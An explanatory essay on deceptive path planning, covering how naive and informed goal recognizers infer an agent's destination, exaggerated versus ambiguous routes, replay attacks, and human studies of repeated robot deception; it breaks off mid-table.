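# Why deception tuned to naive goal recognizers fails against strategic observers

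## How does a simple observer infer a goal, and how is a path built to fool it?

Goal recognition means inferring an agent's goal from the part of its behaviour seen so far. On a map, the goal is a destination. For example, airport security staff might want to know which gate a traveller is walking to. In deceptive path planning, the traveller wants to keep her destination private, assumes that someone is watching, and picks a route that will make the observer guess wrongly or late.

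Many of the standard examples come from security. In *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017), which formalized the problem, Masters and Sardina imagine a convoy taking a VIP to one of five places while an enemy tries to work out where to send an assassin. Cao, Xu and colleagues use the example of trucks carrying cash across a city in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026). Roboticists have been just as interested in games, because an opponent that never bluffs is dull to play against.

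Each case has a start, a short list of candidate goals that both the deceiver and the observer know, and a map with a cost for every move between neighbouring places. The deceiver heads for one of the goals without revealing which. The observer sees the path up to some point and infers the goal from it. Researchers call a software observer a goal recognizer.

How an observer infers a goal depends largely on what it assumes about the agent it is watching. Masters and Vered (2021), in *What's the Context?*, note that designers of goal recognizers must decide whether the agent knows it is being watched and whether it is cooperative or adversarial. Most work on deceptive paths uses a naive observer, which assumes the agent is moving efficiently and honestly towards its goal. An informed observer, which knows the deceiver's method but not its goal, can interpret the same path quite differently.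 Fang, Sadler and Blum (2026), in *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner*, still model the adversary as a passive watcher who expects an optimal path.

### Planning in reverse

A recognizer receives part of a plan and looks for the goal, the reverse of what an ordinary planner does. Older recognizers did this by matching observations against a library of hand-written plans. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, dropped the library and ran a planner for each candidate goal instead. They kept a goal only if at least one optimal plan for it fitted all the observations.

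That test can rule out the true goal after a single wasted step. A year later, Ramírez and Geffner gave an extreme example in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*. An agent starts in the middle of the bottom row of an 11-by-11 grid and wanders to one of six possible goals by a route that is not a shortest route to any of them. The 2009 method would rule out all six.

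They fixed this by scoring each goal. For each one, the planner computes the cost of the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions and the cost of the lowest-cost plan that does not. The gap between them is called the cost difference. As it grows, the probability that an agent heading for that goal would have produced the observations falls exponentially. In the wandering example, three goals are tied as most likely until step 3, a different pair is tied after step 7, and by step 11 the true goal alone is most likely.

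On a map the calculation gets simpler. Masters and Sardina, in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning*, also from 2017, replaced the awkward second cost (the best plan that avoids the observations) with the cost of the cheapest route from start to goal. They proved that the two versions agree except where every cheapest route to a goal runs through the observed points, a case that never came up in their randomly generated tests. Written in its plainest form, the resulting rule is:

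P(G | path) ∝ P(G) · exp(−b · [cost so far + d(s, G) − d(start, G)])

P(G) is the observer's prior probability for goal G, s is the agent's current location, d(x, G) is the cost of the lowest-cost route from x to G, and b is a positive number. The observer computes the right-hand side for every candidate goal and scales the results to sum to 1. The term in brackets is the cost difference, which is the cost of reaching G via the path already taken minus the cost of going straight there from the start. It is zero while the path follows a lowest-cost route to G, and it grows with every detour.

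Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015) use this plain exponential for robots in *Deceptive robot motion*. Ramírez and Geffner, and later Masters and Sardina, pass the cost difference through an S-shaped curve before scaling. This changes the probabilities a little but, with equal priors, keeps the ranking of the goals the same.

Under this rule, the cost of the path so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled, leaving only terms that depend on the start, the goals and the agent's present position. Masters and Sardina proved that the ranking of the goals depends on nothing else, and they suggested computing a "heat map" of the whole terrain in advance. An observer using this rule would reach the same conclusion from one look at the agent's present position as from watching the whole journey.

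The parameter b sets how much efficiency the observer expects. When b is large, a small detour nearly rules a goal out. As b approaches zero, detours have little effect and the observer's probabilities stay close to the priors. *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2021) derives the same kind of observer in a different way and also considers the limiting case, where the observer expects no efficiency at all. That observer learns nothing from movement, so no movement can mislead it, and the paper's planner goes straight to the true goal.

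The belief is generally reasonable, since people and machines mostly do take short routes to their destinations. The psychological literature that Dragan and colleagues draw on also holds that human observers read actions as efficient means to an end. But the belief assumes that whoever is being observed is not trying to fool anybody. Masters and Sardina acknowledge in their conclusion that their observer is rational but naive, in that she does not expect deception. They defend her naivety as reasonable for a first or only meeting.

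### Two goals on a grid

To illustrate the rule, suppose an agent starts at (0, 0) on a grid and can move up, down, left or right, at a cost of 1 per step. The two candidate goals, A at (−3, 6) and B at (3, 6), are each nine steps from the start. The observer initially considers them equally likely and uses b = 1.

The deceiver wants to reach B but first walks three steps left to (−3, 0), directly below A. For goal A, the observer computes a cost difference of 0, from 3 steps taken plus 6 remaining minus 9 for the direct route. An honest traveller to A could have taken the same path. For goal B, the difference is 3 + 12 − 9 = 6, because each step left uses one move and adds another to the remaining distance. The weights are exp(0) = 1 and exp(−6) ≈ 0.0025, so after scaling, the observer gives B a probability of about 0.0025. (The S-shaped version would give about 0.005.) The 2009 test would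 have ruled out B after the first step.

So three steps are enough to make the naive observer about 99.75 per cent sure of the wrong goal. It cannot become any surer, because the distances from any point to A and to B can differ by at most 6, the distance between the goals, and they already differ by 6 at (−3, 0). Walking further left would lengthen the path without making the deception any stronger.

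The deception costs six steps. From (−3, 0) the shortest way to B is twelve, so the whole path takes 15 instead of 9.

The effect is much stronger at higher values of b, where the observer more strongly expects efficient movement. At b = 0.1, the same three steps leave B with a probability of about 0.35, which is hardly a deception. At b = 2, the probability is about six in a million.

### Exaggeration and ambiguity

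A deceptive planner applies the observer's rule to its own possible paths, predicts what the observer would conclude at each moment, and searches for the path whose conclusions are most favourable to the deceiver. Dragan and colleagues define the aim as minimizing the probability the observer assigns to the true goal, summed over the whole motion. They also define separate objectives for the different styles of deception that people use.

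Exaggeration means moving so as to suggest a false goal, the decoy, as strongly as possible:

maximise ∫ P(decoy | path up to t) dt

Ambiguity means keeping the goals level for as long as possible:

minimise ∫ |P(true goal | path up to t) − P(other goal | path up to t)| dt

With only two candidate goals, exaggeration is the same as minimising the probability of the true goal, because the two probabilities sum to one. Dragan and colleagues also define a switching strategy, which alternates between suggesting one goal and suggesting the other. Their program starts with the straight path to the true goal and bends it in small steps until no small change improves the score.

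Both styles come from writing on deception in war and diplomacy, which distinguishes simulation, "showing the false", from dissimulation, "hiding the real". Masters and Sardina applied the distinction to paths. A step shows the false if the observer gives some other goal a strictly higher probability than the true one. It hides the real if some other goal has at least as high a probability as the true one. Fang and colleagues describe the field as having converged on these two strategies. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) still uses the same cost-difference observer, with a decoy objective and an ambiguous one, but it weights early moments more heavily than late ones and extends ambiguity to any number of goals.

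On the grid, between the columns of A and B and no higher than their row, the observer's probability for B depends only on the deceiver's horizontal position. It is 0.5 anywhere on the middle column, about 0.88 one step to the right and about 0.12 one step to the left. An ambiguous deceiver therefore walks straight up the middle to (0, 6) and then turns right. An exaggerating one can go left to (−3, 0), up to A, and then along the top row to B. The table compares these paths with that of an honest traveller who goes right first and then up. The last column shows the average of the observer's probability for B after each step.

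| Route to B | Steps | Last place where B is not in the lead | Average probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: right, then up | 9 | (0, 0) | 0.98 |
| Ambiguous: up the middle, then right | 9 | (0, 6) | 0.65 |
| Exaggerated: left, up through A, then right | 15 | (0, 6) | 0.24 |

Exaggeration does much better than ambiguity when measured by the average probability of the true goal. It would also do better on the plain sum, at 3.7 against 5.9, even though its sum covers six more steps. This is because an ambiguous path with two goals can at best hold the true goal's probability at one half, whereas an exaggerated path can push it almost to zero and keep it there. Dragan and colleagues find the same pattern in their continuous version, and describe the observer under exaggeration as "confidently wrong".

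The exaggerated route passes through A and keeps going. One step beyond A, at (−2, 6), the naive observer still gives A a probability of 98 per cent, because its rule uses only the deceiver's current position. Masters and Sardina noticed this about their own simplest strategy, in which the deceiver walks to the decoy first. They remark that a human would see at once that an agent who reaches a place without stopping was never going there, while the software still favours the decoy well after the agent has passed it.

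### How far a deception lasts

The table's third column uses a different measure. Masters and Sardina call a step truthful if the observer gives the true goal a higher probability than every other candidate, and deceptive otherwise. If the observer can follow the whole path, it ends truthfully because the observer sees where it stops. Such a path therefore has a last deceptive point, after which every step is truthful. The later this point comes, the less of the path the deceiver has to travel while the observer considers the true goal most likely.

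A path can delay its last deceptive point indefinitely by going in circles, so Masters and Sardina measure how late that point comes by progress toward the goal rather than by steps taken. Progress is the distance from the start to the goal minus the distance from the point to the goal. On the grid, the start is nine steps from the goal and (0, 6) is three steps from it, so a deceiver at (0, 6) has kept up its deception through six steps' worth of progress. This figure is the same for the ambiguous walker, who got there in six steps, and the exaggerating one, who took twelve.

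Neither can do better, because against this observer no position within a certain distance of the true goal is deceptive. Masters and Sardina derive a formula for that distance that needs no probabilities. The tipping point should lie on a shortest route between the true goal and a rival, where their cost differences are equal. If its distance from B is x, its distance from A is 6 − x, and the cost differences match when x − 9 = (6 − x) − 9, which gives x = 3. In general, the distance is half of [d(true goal, rival) + d(start, true goal) − d(start, rival)], using whichever rival makes it smallest. The layout alone determines how close a deceiver can get to its goal before this observer identifies the goal, which happens early if the goals are far apart.

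By this measure exaggeration looks wasteful, and the tests in *Deceptive Path-Planning* support this. Masters and Sardina took 50 problems from video-game maps, added three false goals to each, and compared four strategies with the shortest path, which had an average length of 216. Walking to a decoy first averaged 375 and was deceptive at every checkpoint before the unavoidable truthful stretch. Heading straight for the best last deceptive point averaged only 245, but many of those paths gave the goal away in the middle. Depending on the checkpoint, between 62 and 92 per cent of them were deceptive. The third strategy modified this one to favour the decoy whenever there was a choice of route, and it did no better. The fourth searched for the shortest path that avoided every truthful place on the way. It averaged 249, about 15 per cent longer than the shortest path, and was also deceptive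 at every checkpoint. It took several hundred times as much computing time as the other strategies, although a heat map prepared in advance would remove most of that.

The best strategy therefore depends on the deceiver's aim. If the deceiver only needs to keep the true goal from ranking first until late, a short path that keeps the goals equally likely is enough, and on the grid it takes no extra steps. If the observer's degree of belief matters (say, because a confident observer will send its guards to A and an unsure one will split them), exaggeration is worth its six extra steps. Masters and Sardina concentrated on how far along the path a deception lasts and left its strength at each step for later work. Dragan and colleagues scored strength and also tested it on people.

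### What people guessed at first sight

The human studies in *Deceptive robot motion* show what deceivers do without guidance and test whether the rule roughly matches how people infer goals from watching a path.

For the first study, Dragan and colleagues asked six novices and a senior animator to draw paths for a simple disc-shaped robot in eleven layouts of start and goals. When asked how they would normally expect the robot to move, all the novices drew a straight line. When drawing deceptive paths, they exaggerated towards the other goal in 67 per cent of cases, often circling it before moving on. They switched between goals in 14 per cent, and simply went to the wrong goal before turning to the right one in another 7. Only about 5 per cent of the paths were ambiguous. The animator drew one path of each main kind and judged the decoy version more deceptive, because a viewer would believe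 in the wrong goal for longer and with more confidence. Six people is a tiny sample, and some of them said they varied their strategies just to try something new, but the preference for exaggeration is strong enough to take seriously.

The second study tested whether such paths work. The researchers recruited 240 people online and kept the 234 who passed a control question. Each watched one clip of the robot, cut off near the beginning, middle or end of its path, then guessed the goal and rated their confidence. The clips showed a novice's path, the animator's path, the program's computed path or a straight line to the true goal. All three deceptive paths misled viewers far more than the straight line did, except the computed path near its end, when 65 per cent of viewers guessed correctly. The computed path was a smooth curve that began to turn early. The novice's path, which hovered around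 the decoy, misled viewers the longest.

The third study compared exaggeration, ambiguity and switching. It recruited 360 people, kept 313, and used clips cut at six points along the path. Exaggeration misled the most viewers, followed by ambiguity, and the differences between all three were statistically significant. Ambiguity kept the rate of correct guesses near one half, as the model predicts, but it also produced false confidence in some viewers, which the model does not account for. Many viewers were unsure, yet a surprising number said the robot was "clearly" heading for one goal or the other when it was moving straight up the middle.

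In a fourth study, viewers watched a real robot arm reach for one of two bottles. Their comments suggest that the naive observer is a fair model of a person with no reason for suspicion. Those who were fooled said the arm's first movement would have been inefficient if it had been going for the other bottle, which is the same reasoning as the cost-difference rule. When the arm finally swung across, some of them interpreted this as an adjustment of its angle.

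Savas and colleagues later ran two more comparisons online, again with a single clip per person. In the first, 320 people judged paths from four algorithms on a nine-by-nine grid with obstacles. The new planner finds the best exaggerated path overall, while Dragan's finds only the best one nearby. The new planner's paths produced wrong guesses ten times as often as the shortest path and twice as often as Dragan's. Walking to the decoy first also did well. It did badly in the second comparison, with 240 people and four goals, because the decoy nearest the true goal happened to lie on the way to it, so the "deceptive" path was simply the shortest one. This result shows that the choice of decoy matters as much as the strategy. Neither comparison included an ambiguous path, because Savas and colleagues reasoned that Dragan's study had already shown ambiguity to be the weaker strategy. The evidence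 that exaggeration fools people better than ambiguity therefore still comes only from those 313 people and one layout of two goals.

The advantage of exaggerated motion also depended on viewers who had never caught the robot bluffing. Dragan and colleagues showed each person only one clip so that nothing seen earlier could influence the answer, which is sound practice for measuring a first impression. When the same researchers later had the robot deceive people several times in a row, exaggeration lost its lead. One participant had anticipated this problem. Asked to deceive an onlooker with an arm movement, this person reached normally towards the wrong object and refused to exaggerate, saying that in a game an exaggerated reach would make the opponent suspicious.

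## Why does expecting a trick expose the goal?

The participant who refused to exaggerate a reach was thinking of an opponent who knows that people bluff. Such an opponent can often work backwards from the bluff to the real goal, and with two candidate goals a single step may be enough.

A deceptive planner takes a map, a start, a list of candidate goals, a model of the observer and the true goal, and returns a path. The informed observer has every input except the true goal, so for that observer the planner is a rule that assigns a path to each goal. If the rule assigns each goal a different path, the observer can identify the goal from the path, however badly the same path would mislead a naive observer. The observer needs to see only enough of the path to rule out the paths assigned to other goals.

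On the grid from the last section, an exaggerating deceiver bound for B at (3, 6) walks left to (−3, 0), up through A at (−3, 6) and then right along the top row. The same planner, run for A, produces the mirror image, which goes right to (3, 0), up through B and then left. When the B-bound deceiver reaches (−3, 0), the naive observer gives B a probability of 0.0025. The informed observer knows that this planner sends only B-bound agents to the left, so it can give B a probability of 1 after the first step.

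If an honest traveller had turned right towards B, the naive observer would have assigned B a probability of only 0.88 after one step. So the deceiver reveals more to the informed observer than an honest traveller reveals to the naive one, despite walking six extra steps.

The planner separates the goals in this way because it is good at deceiving the naive observer. An agent bound for B misleads that observer most by looking like one bound for A, and vice versa. Optimizing against the naive observer therefore pushes the two paths apart, which makes them easy to tell from each other.

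### Two likelihoods

Both observers use Bayes' rule, and both can start from the same priors:

P(G | path) ∝ P(path | G) · P(G)

Naive and strategic observers disagree about P(path | G), the probability that an agent with goal G would move like this. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) first models how the observer expects an agent to behave for each goal, then computes the observer's beliefs from that model. The expected behaviour is again roughly a lowest-cost path. Cao and colleagues describe a version for agents that learn by trial and error, which adds up how far each action falls short of the best one for a given goal.

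Both of these likelihoods assume honest planning. For a deceptive planner that always returns the same path for the same goal, the likelihood is instead 1 if the planner's path for G begins with the observed steps and 0 otherwise.

| Observer's model of the agent | Weight for A at (−3, 0) | Weight for B at (−3, 0) | Resulting probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest planning, b = 1 | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
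| Exaggerating planner | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Bayes' rule works correctly in both rows. The naive observer goes wrong because it has the wrong model of the agent, and changing b can't fix that. At (−3, 0) the observer's probability for B is 1/(1 + exp(6b)), which rises towards one half as b falls to zero but never exceeds it. A naive observer that tolerates a lot of waste can therefore become undecided between A and B, but never favour B.

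Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning: A Bayesian Game Approach*, criticize earlier work on this point. They describe it as typically a one-sided optimization, in which the deceiver knows how the observer infers goals and the observer makes no allowance for deception. The observer in their own model updates its belief after every step like this:

new belief in G ∝ old belief in G · γ(step | history, G)

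Here γ is the probability that the deceiver's own strategy for G would take that step. The formula does not include efficiency, so if the strategy for B takes wasteful steps, such steps are evidence for B.

### When only some agents bluff

Few observers watch a population made up entirely of deceivers. Suppose that a share q of the agents on the grid are exaggerating deceivers and the rest are honest. Both groups head for A and B equally often, and honest agents turn towards their goal first and then walk up. The agents who set off to the left are then honest ones going to A, who make up (1 − q)/2 of the population, and deceivers going to B, who make up q/2. So:

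P(B | left) = (q/2) / (q/2 + (1 − q)/2) = q

The observer should guess A if q is below one half and B if it is above. At exactly one half, the observer learns nothing from the direction.

Exaggeration can work even on an observer who knows about it, provided that most people taking the same route are honest. If 5 per cent of the travellers who go left are bluffing, the observer's best guess for any of them is still A. That guess is right 95 per cent of the time, but wrong for every deceiver.

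The probability stays at q for nine steps because an honest traveller to A walks the same nine squares. On the tenth step, the deceiver moves away from A, and an observer who allows for bluffing gives B a probability of 1, while the naive rule still favours A.

The threshold of one half depends on the assumption that every honest traveller to A turns left at once. There are 84 shortest routes from the start to A, and only one of them begins with three steps to the left. If honest travellers choose among the 84 at random, a path that goes all the way left before it goes up is rare among them and universal among the deceivers. Write h for the share of honest travellers to A who would have made the steps seen so far. Then:

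P(B | left) = q / (q + (1 − q) · h)

and the best guess flips at q = h/(1 + h). After three steps to the left h is 1/84, so the guess flips to B if more than one agent in 85 is a deceiver. The table gives the probability of B when 10 per cent of agents are deceivers.

| Steps left so far | Naive observer, b = 1 | 10% deceivers, honest agents turn first | 10% deceivers, honest agents pick any shortest route |
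|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

In the last column, the steps that persuade the naive observer that the goal is A make the suspicious observer think B is more likely. A path can fit A perfectly and still point to A more emphatically than the path of someone really going there. The calculation assumes that the observer knows how honest people walk, and a deceiver who copied their habits all the way to A would bring the probability of B back down to q.

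### More than two goals

When there are only two possible goals, the observer needs to know little about the planner. If the agent always heads toward the wrong goal, the real one must be the other. With a third goal, the deceiver's choice of decoy matters.

Put a goal C at (0, 9). It is nine steps from the start, like A and B, and each of the three goals is six steps from the other two. An agent at (−3, 0) now leaves the naive observer with a probability of about 0.995 for A and 0.0025 each for B and C. What an informed observer concludes depends on how the planner picks its decoys:

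- If the planner uses B as the decoy for A, C for B and A for C, each decoy belongs to one true goal. Walking towards A identifies C with certainty.
- If it uses A as the decoy for both B and C, walking towards A leaves those two goals at one half each. But the planner still needs some other decoy when A is the true goal. If that is B, any agent who bluffs towards B must be going to A.
- If it picks at random between the two wrong goals, any bluff leaves two candidates at one half each.

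Choosing the decoy at random is the safest of the three options for the deceiver, but the observer still learns something. With n equally likely goals, the bluff rules out the decoy and raises the true goal's probability from 1/n to 1/(n − 1). In Masters and Sardina's example of a convoy with five possible destinations, the probability rises from one in five to one in four. The increase is small when there are many goals, but the deceiver has taken a detour that leaves the informed observer knowing more than if the agent had stood still.

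### The replay attack

An observer doesn't have to reason this out, because a computer can do it under two conditions given in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024). The observer must have the deceiver's algorithm and the means to run it, and must be able to run it on different inputs, for example with another candidate set as the true goal. The observer can then carry out a replay attack, running the planner once for each candidate and discarding every goal whose path doesn't match what the agent has done so far.

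The procedure is similar to Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 method of goal recognition, but it uses the deceiver's planner instead of a non-deceptive one. It needs little computation, only one planning run per goal, and an observer who knows the agent's starting point can do these runs before the agent sets off.

Like exaggerated paths, plans that hide the goal behind limited sensors are at risk. In *Privacy Preserving Plans in Partially Observable Environments*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2016) have the agent follow paths that may lead to several goals while the observer sees only part of what it does. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) generalizes this to k-ambiguous plans, whose observations are consistent with at least k goals. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a robot fetching one of several medical kits while an adversary tracks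 it through a coarse GPS signal. The robot takes a four-step route whose signal is consistent with two of the kits. The adversary reruns the robot's algorithm with a different kit as the true goal, compares the signals, and identifies which goal produced the original signal.

A plan can fit two goals and still fail in this way because an observation fits a goal whenever some plan for that goal would have produced it. In the replay attack, the observer checks whether this particular planner would have chosen that plan. The first nine steps of the exaggerated route to B also fit both goals, since a traveller to A could walk every one of them, but the exaggerating planner would never send an agent to A that way.

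Bernardini, Fagnani and Franco (2020), in *An Optimization Approach to Robust Goal Obfuscation*, define disclosure by the stricter standard. A path discloses its destination at step t if every path the deceiver might use that looks the same up to step t leads to that destination.

An example on a ten-by-ten grid with four destinations shows the difference. The paths for each destination are first chosen separately, to keep that destination hidden as long as possible within a fixed budget. Deception is measured by the number of steps an agent can take before its goal becomes clear. Once an observer has learned which paths the deceiver uses, that number drops to zero for one of the destinations, so the agent's first move reveals its goal. Planning the paths jointly for all four destinations, within the same budget, keeps the number at four whatever the observer learns. Separate planning fails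 because it suits only an observer who compares each path with every path on the map, rather than with just those the deceiver uses.

### A definition of security

Kulkarni, Klenk and colleagues (2018), in *Resource Bounded Goal Obfuscation in Adversarial Environments*, proposed a definition of security that rules out the replay attack. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, a survey of how agents reveal and hide their intentions, trace it to "independence of inputs", an idea from research on secure computation. A planning algorithm is secure if it produces the same observations whichever of the protected goals it receives as the true one:

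obs(plan(G₁)) = obs(plan(G₂)) = … = obs(plan(Gₖ))

An adversary who reruns such a planner gets the same output every time and learns nothing. The observations are equally likely under all k goals, so by Bayes' rule the adversary's beliefs about those goals keep their initial proportions.

The definition applies to the algorithm, so nobody can check it from a single path. Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with a grid whose first row is hidden from the observer. One plan there produces observations that fit three goals, and another produces observations that fit two of the same three. Either plan would hide the goal from an observer who had only the observations. But a planner that uses the first plan for one goal and switches to the second when rerun for another is not secure, because the switch reveals which goal it was given. Many private plans are therefore insecure, although every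 secure plan is private. The survey applies this criticism to the plans of Keren and colleagues, because when the adversary reruns the algorithm with the decoy as its goal, the real goal may not become the new decoy.

This kind of security is hard to achieve on an open map. If the observer can follow the agent all the way, the paths to A and B must eventually differ because they end in different places. They can then match only for an initial stretch, and Chakraborti and colleagues note that such partial solutions are most often all a planner can get. Kulkarni and colleagues modeled an observer whose sensors confuse some actions and states with others, so observations can stay identical for longer. Their planner uses a heuristic that makes it incomplete, so it can miss a solution that exists.

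Cryptographers have worked with a similar standard since the nineteenth century. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher must stay secure even if its design falls into enemy hands, so only the key has to be secret. The mathematician Claude Shannon later stated the assumption as "the enemy knows the system". The principle was practical because the telegraph had put ciphers into wide use in the field, where codebooks could be captured, and a short key is easy to replace after a capture, unlike a whole system.

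The same reasoning applies to deceptive paths. A firm that moves cash can change the destination every day, but it will probably use the same planning software for years. Every trip gives an observer another example of how the software plans routes, so it would be rash to rely on the method staying secret.

In the parallel with cryptography, a deterministic planner has no key. Its only secret input is the goal, which corresponds to the message. An eavesdropper who knows that a message is either "attack" or "retreat" can encrypt both words and see which result matches the intercepted text, provided he can run the cipher and it always encrypts the same message the same way. Modern public-key systems prevent this by mixing fresh random numbers into every encryption. A path planner can also add randomness, but this can't hide the goal forever, as encryption can hide a message, because the path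 must eventually reach the goal.

### Where the inversion breaks down

Expecting a trick exposes the goal only if different goals produce different paths. An ambiguous deceiver on the grid walks straight up the middle to (0, 6) whether it is going to A or to B, so the informed observer gives each goal a probability of one half for six steps, as the naive one does. After the turn, the informed observer becomes certain a little sooner. Averaged over the nine steps, its probability for B is 0.67, against 0.65 for the naive observer. For the exaggerated route, the same average rises from 0.24 for the naive observer to 1 for the informed one. This reverses the ranking of the two styles, although neither path has changed. The ambiguous path also works with the third goal at (0, 9), because the walk up the middle to (0, 6) lies on a shortest route to all three goals and leaves each with a probability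 of one third.

Randomness also prevents the inversion, because one goal can then produce several paths and one path can come from several goals. A deceiver on the two-goal grid could toss a coin before each trip, exaggerating on heads and walking honestly on tails. The formula for the mixed population still applies, with q as the probability that a single agent bluffs. When q is one half, the observer learns nothing from the first step, even if they know about the coin. The average trip then takes 12 steps instead of 9.

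Sreedharan and colleagues use randomness to protect a k-ambiguous planner. The deceiver draws a set of k goals that includes the true one, picks one of the k at random as a stand-in, and runs the planner as if the stand-in were the true goal. It then looks for a plan that reaches the true goal while producing the same observations. An adversary who reruns the planner can at best discover the stand-in, which is no more likely than the others to be the true goal. Sreedharan and colleagues argue that even an adversary with unlimited computing power will infer the true goal with a probability of at most 1/k, provided the goals are independent of one another. The bound also requires the k goals to be equally likely beforehand, since an observer with good reason to expect one of them will still expect it. The method only works if the observer can't see everything, because the real plan has to look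 like a plan for a different goal.

Mistakes make the observer less certain but don't change its best guess if they are rare enough. Suppose every agent, honest or deceptive, sets off in the wrong direction by accident with probability e. The probability of B after a start to the left becomes q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e. If everyone is a deceiver and one in ten sets off the wrong way, the observer's certainty drops from 1 to 0.9. The direction carries less information as e approaches one half, and none at one half, but for any smaller e the best guess still flips at q = 1/2.

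A more serious difficulty is that an observer may mistake deception for carelessness. Agents who start to the left and end up at B might be bluffing, lost, or running an errand on the way. An observer committed to the honest model will explain their behavior by lowering b, the amount of efficiency it expects, which can raise its probability for B no higher than one half.

Finally, the observer may not know the method, or may be wrong about it. If the observer expects exaggeration from everyone and only 5 per cent of agents are deceivers, it will misread the other 95 per cent. It may also see something its model rules out. The exaggerating planner would never walk straight up the middle for either goal, so if an agent does, both likelihoods are zero and Bayes' rule gives no answer. Rostobaya and colleagues apply the rule wherever they can and leave the observer's beliefs unspecified elsewhere.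 In 2018 Chakraborti and colleagues found that researchers had barely explored the many cases between full knowledge of the planner and complete ignorance. None of the work they surveyed on hiding goals considered an observer who misunderstands the agent in any way beyond limits on what it can see or compute.

An observer in that middle ground can also use the record of earlier trips. If it knows how often agents who set off to the left have ended up at B, it can guess the goal without the deceiver's code or a theory of why agents take detours.

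## What happens when the observer meets the same trick again?

The simplest observer that learns from experience counts past outcomes. On the two-goal grid, it records where each agent that first turned left ended up, and predicts that the next one will go where most of the others went. Suppose it has watched ten honest agents turn left and walk to A. If exaggerating deceivers then start to turn left before going to B, the counts are equal after ten of them, and after the eleventh the observer predicts B.

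The less weight an observer gives to old trips, the sooner it changes its guess. An observer that goes only by the latest trip changes its guess after a single bluff. One that counts every trip equally, and has first watched a thousand honest travellers, would need a thousand bluffs. People are much closer to the first kind of observer.

### Six rounds with the same robot

In the last of their seven studies, Dragan and colleagues had a robot try to deceive the same people six times. They recruited 60 people online, 20 for each of three strategies, and kept the 51 who passed a control question. Everyone watched a simple disc-shaped robot in six layouts with two possible goals each. Each clip stopped halfway so the viewer could guess the goal and rate their confidence, then played the rest of the path, which showed the viewer whether the robot had fooled them.

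One group saw an exaggerated path every time and another saw an ambiguous one. For the third group, the researchers derived a strategy from a small game. In each round, the robot either lies by exaggerating towards the false goal or tells the truth by exaggerating just as much towards the real one, and the viewer decides whether to believe the path. If the viewer guesses correctly, the viewer gains a point and the robot loses one. The robot's best policy in this game is to lie at random half the time. Since nobody expects a trick at first, the researchers had the robot lie in round 1 and follow the even mixture afterwards, lying in rounds 2, 4 and 6 and telling the truth in rounds 3 and 5.

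In the first round, the exaggerated path fooled every viewer in both groups that saw it, while the ambiguous path fooled only about 40 per cent. By the sixth round, the ambiguous path fooled viewers significantly more often than the exaggerated one. Over all six rounds, the ambiguous path fooled viewers about half the time and the exaggerated path somewhat less often, but the difference was not significant. The mixed strategy fooled viewers significantly more often than either.

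The overall figure for exaggeration suggests that some viewers, after only a handful of clips, began to use the inversion described in the last section: they read the path backwards and guessed the goal it pointed away from. A viewer who ignores the path is wrong half the time. Exaggeration fooled everyone in round 1, so its average over six rounds can fall below one half only if viewers were wrong in fewer than 40 per cent of the later rounds.

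### Why the mixture did best

The mixed strategy worked best because an occasional honest path was enough to keep viewers believing the deceptive ones. Even late in the sequence, these viewers tended to guess wrong when the path was deceptive and right when it was honest. By then, viewers in the exaggeration group had largely stopped trusting the robot's path.

The mixture also causes problems for viewers who do try to learn. The table shows the results of applying three simple rules to the study's sequence of lies and truths.

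| Round | Robot | Viewer who always believes the path | Viewer who disbelieves it after the first lie | Viewer who expects a repeat of the previous round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lies | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2 | Lies | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 3 | Tells the truth | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 4 | Lies | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 5 | Tells the truth | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 6 | Lies | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
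| Total wrong | | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Against a robot that exaggerates every time, the believer would be wrong in all six rounds, and the other two viewers would be wrong only in the first. By mixing, the robot causes two fewer mistakes by the believer, but two more by the second viewer and four more by the third. The people in the study behaved most like the believer.

The particular sequence helped too. The robot lied four times, compared with the average of 3.5 expected from a lie in round 1 and a fair coin for the other five. Ayub, Morales and Banerjee (2019), in *An Adaptive Markov Process for Robot Deception*, object that the six paths were fixed in advance. They think the study amounts to showing six different paths once each, and that a person who saw the same six again would not fall for them.

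The sample is small, so it can support conclusions only about large effects. Each group had about 17 people, so the 40 per cent fooled by ambiguity in round 1 made roughly seven wrong guesses, which is not clearly different from half. The main statistical test also seems to overstate the certainty of its result. Its reported degrees of freedom, 295, are close to the total number of answers, 306, which suggests that it treated the answers as nearly independent, although each person gave six. This matters less for the round 6 comparison, which uses one answer per person.

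The study is therefore decent evidence that exaggeration loses its lead within a few rounds, but weak evidence about how far apart the three strategies end up. Dragan and colleagues expected the mixture's advantage over ambiguity to disappear in a much longer series, once half the viewers had stopped trusting the robot.

### Learning from the last case

Separate evidence that people adjust to how often somebody bluffs comes from basketball. In a head fake, a player looks one way and passes the other, and defenders usually react more slowly to such a pass. In *Context-specific adaptation for head fakes in basketball* (Güldenpenning, Böer and colleagues, 2024), 34 sports science students saw photographs of three players and pressed a key for the direction of each pass as fast as they could. One player faked on 20 per cent of passes, one on 50 and one on 80. The students knew these rates, and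 each responded to 360 passes.

| Player's rate of fakes | Reaction to an honest pass | Reaction to a fake | Errors on honest passes | Errors on fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 332 ms | 349 ms | 2.2% | 6.1% |
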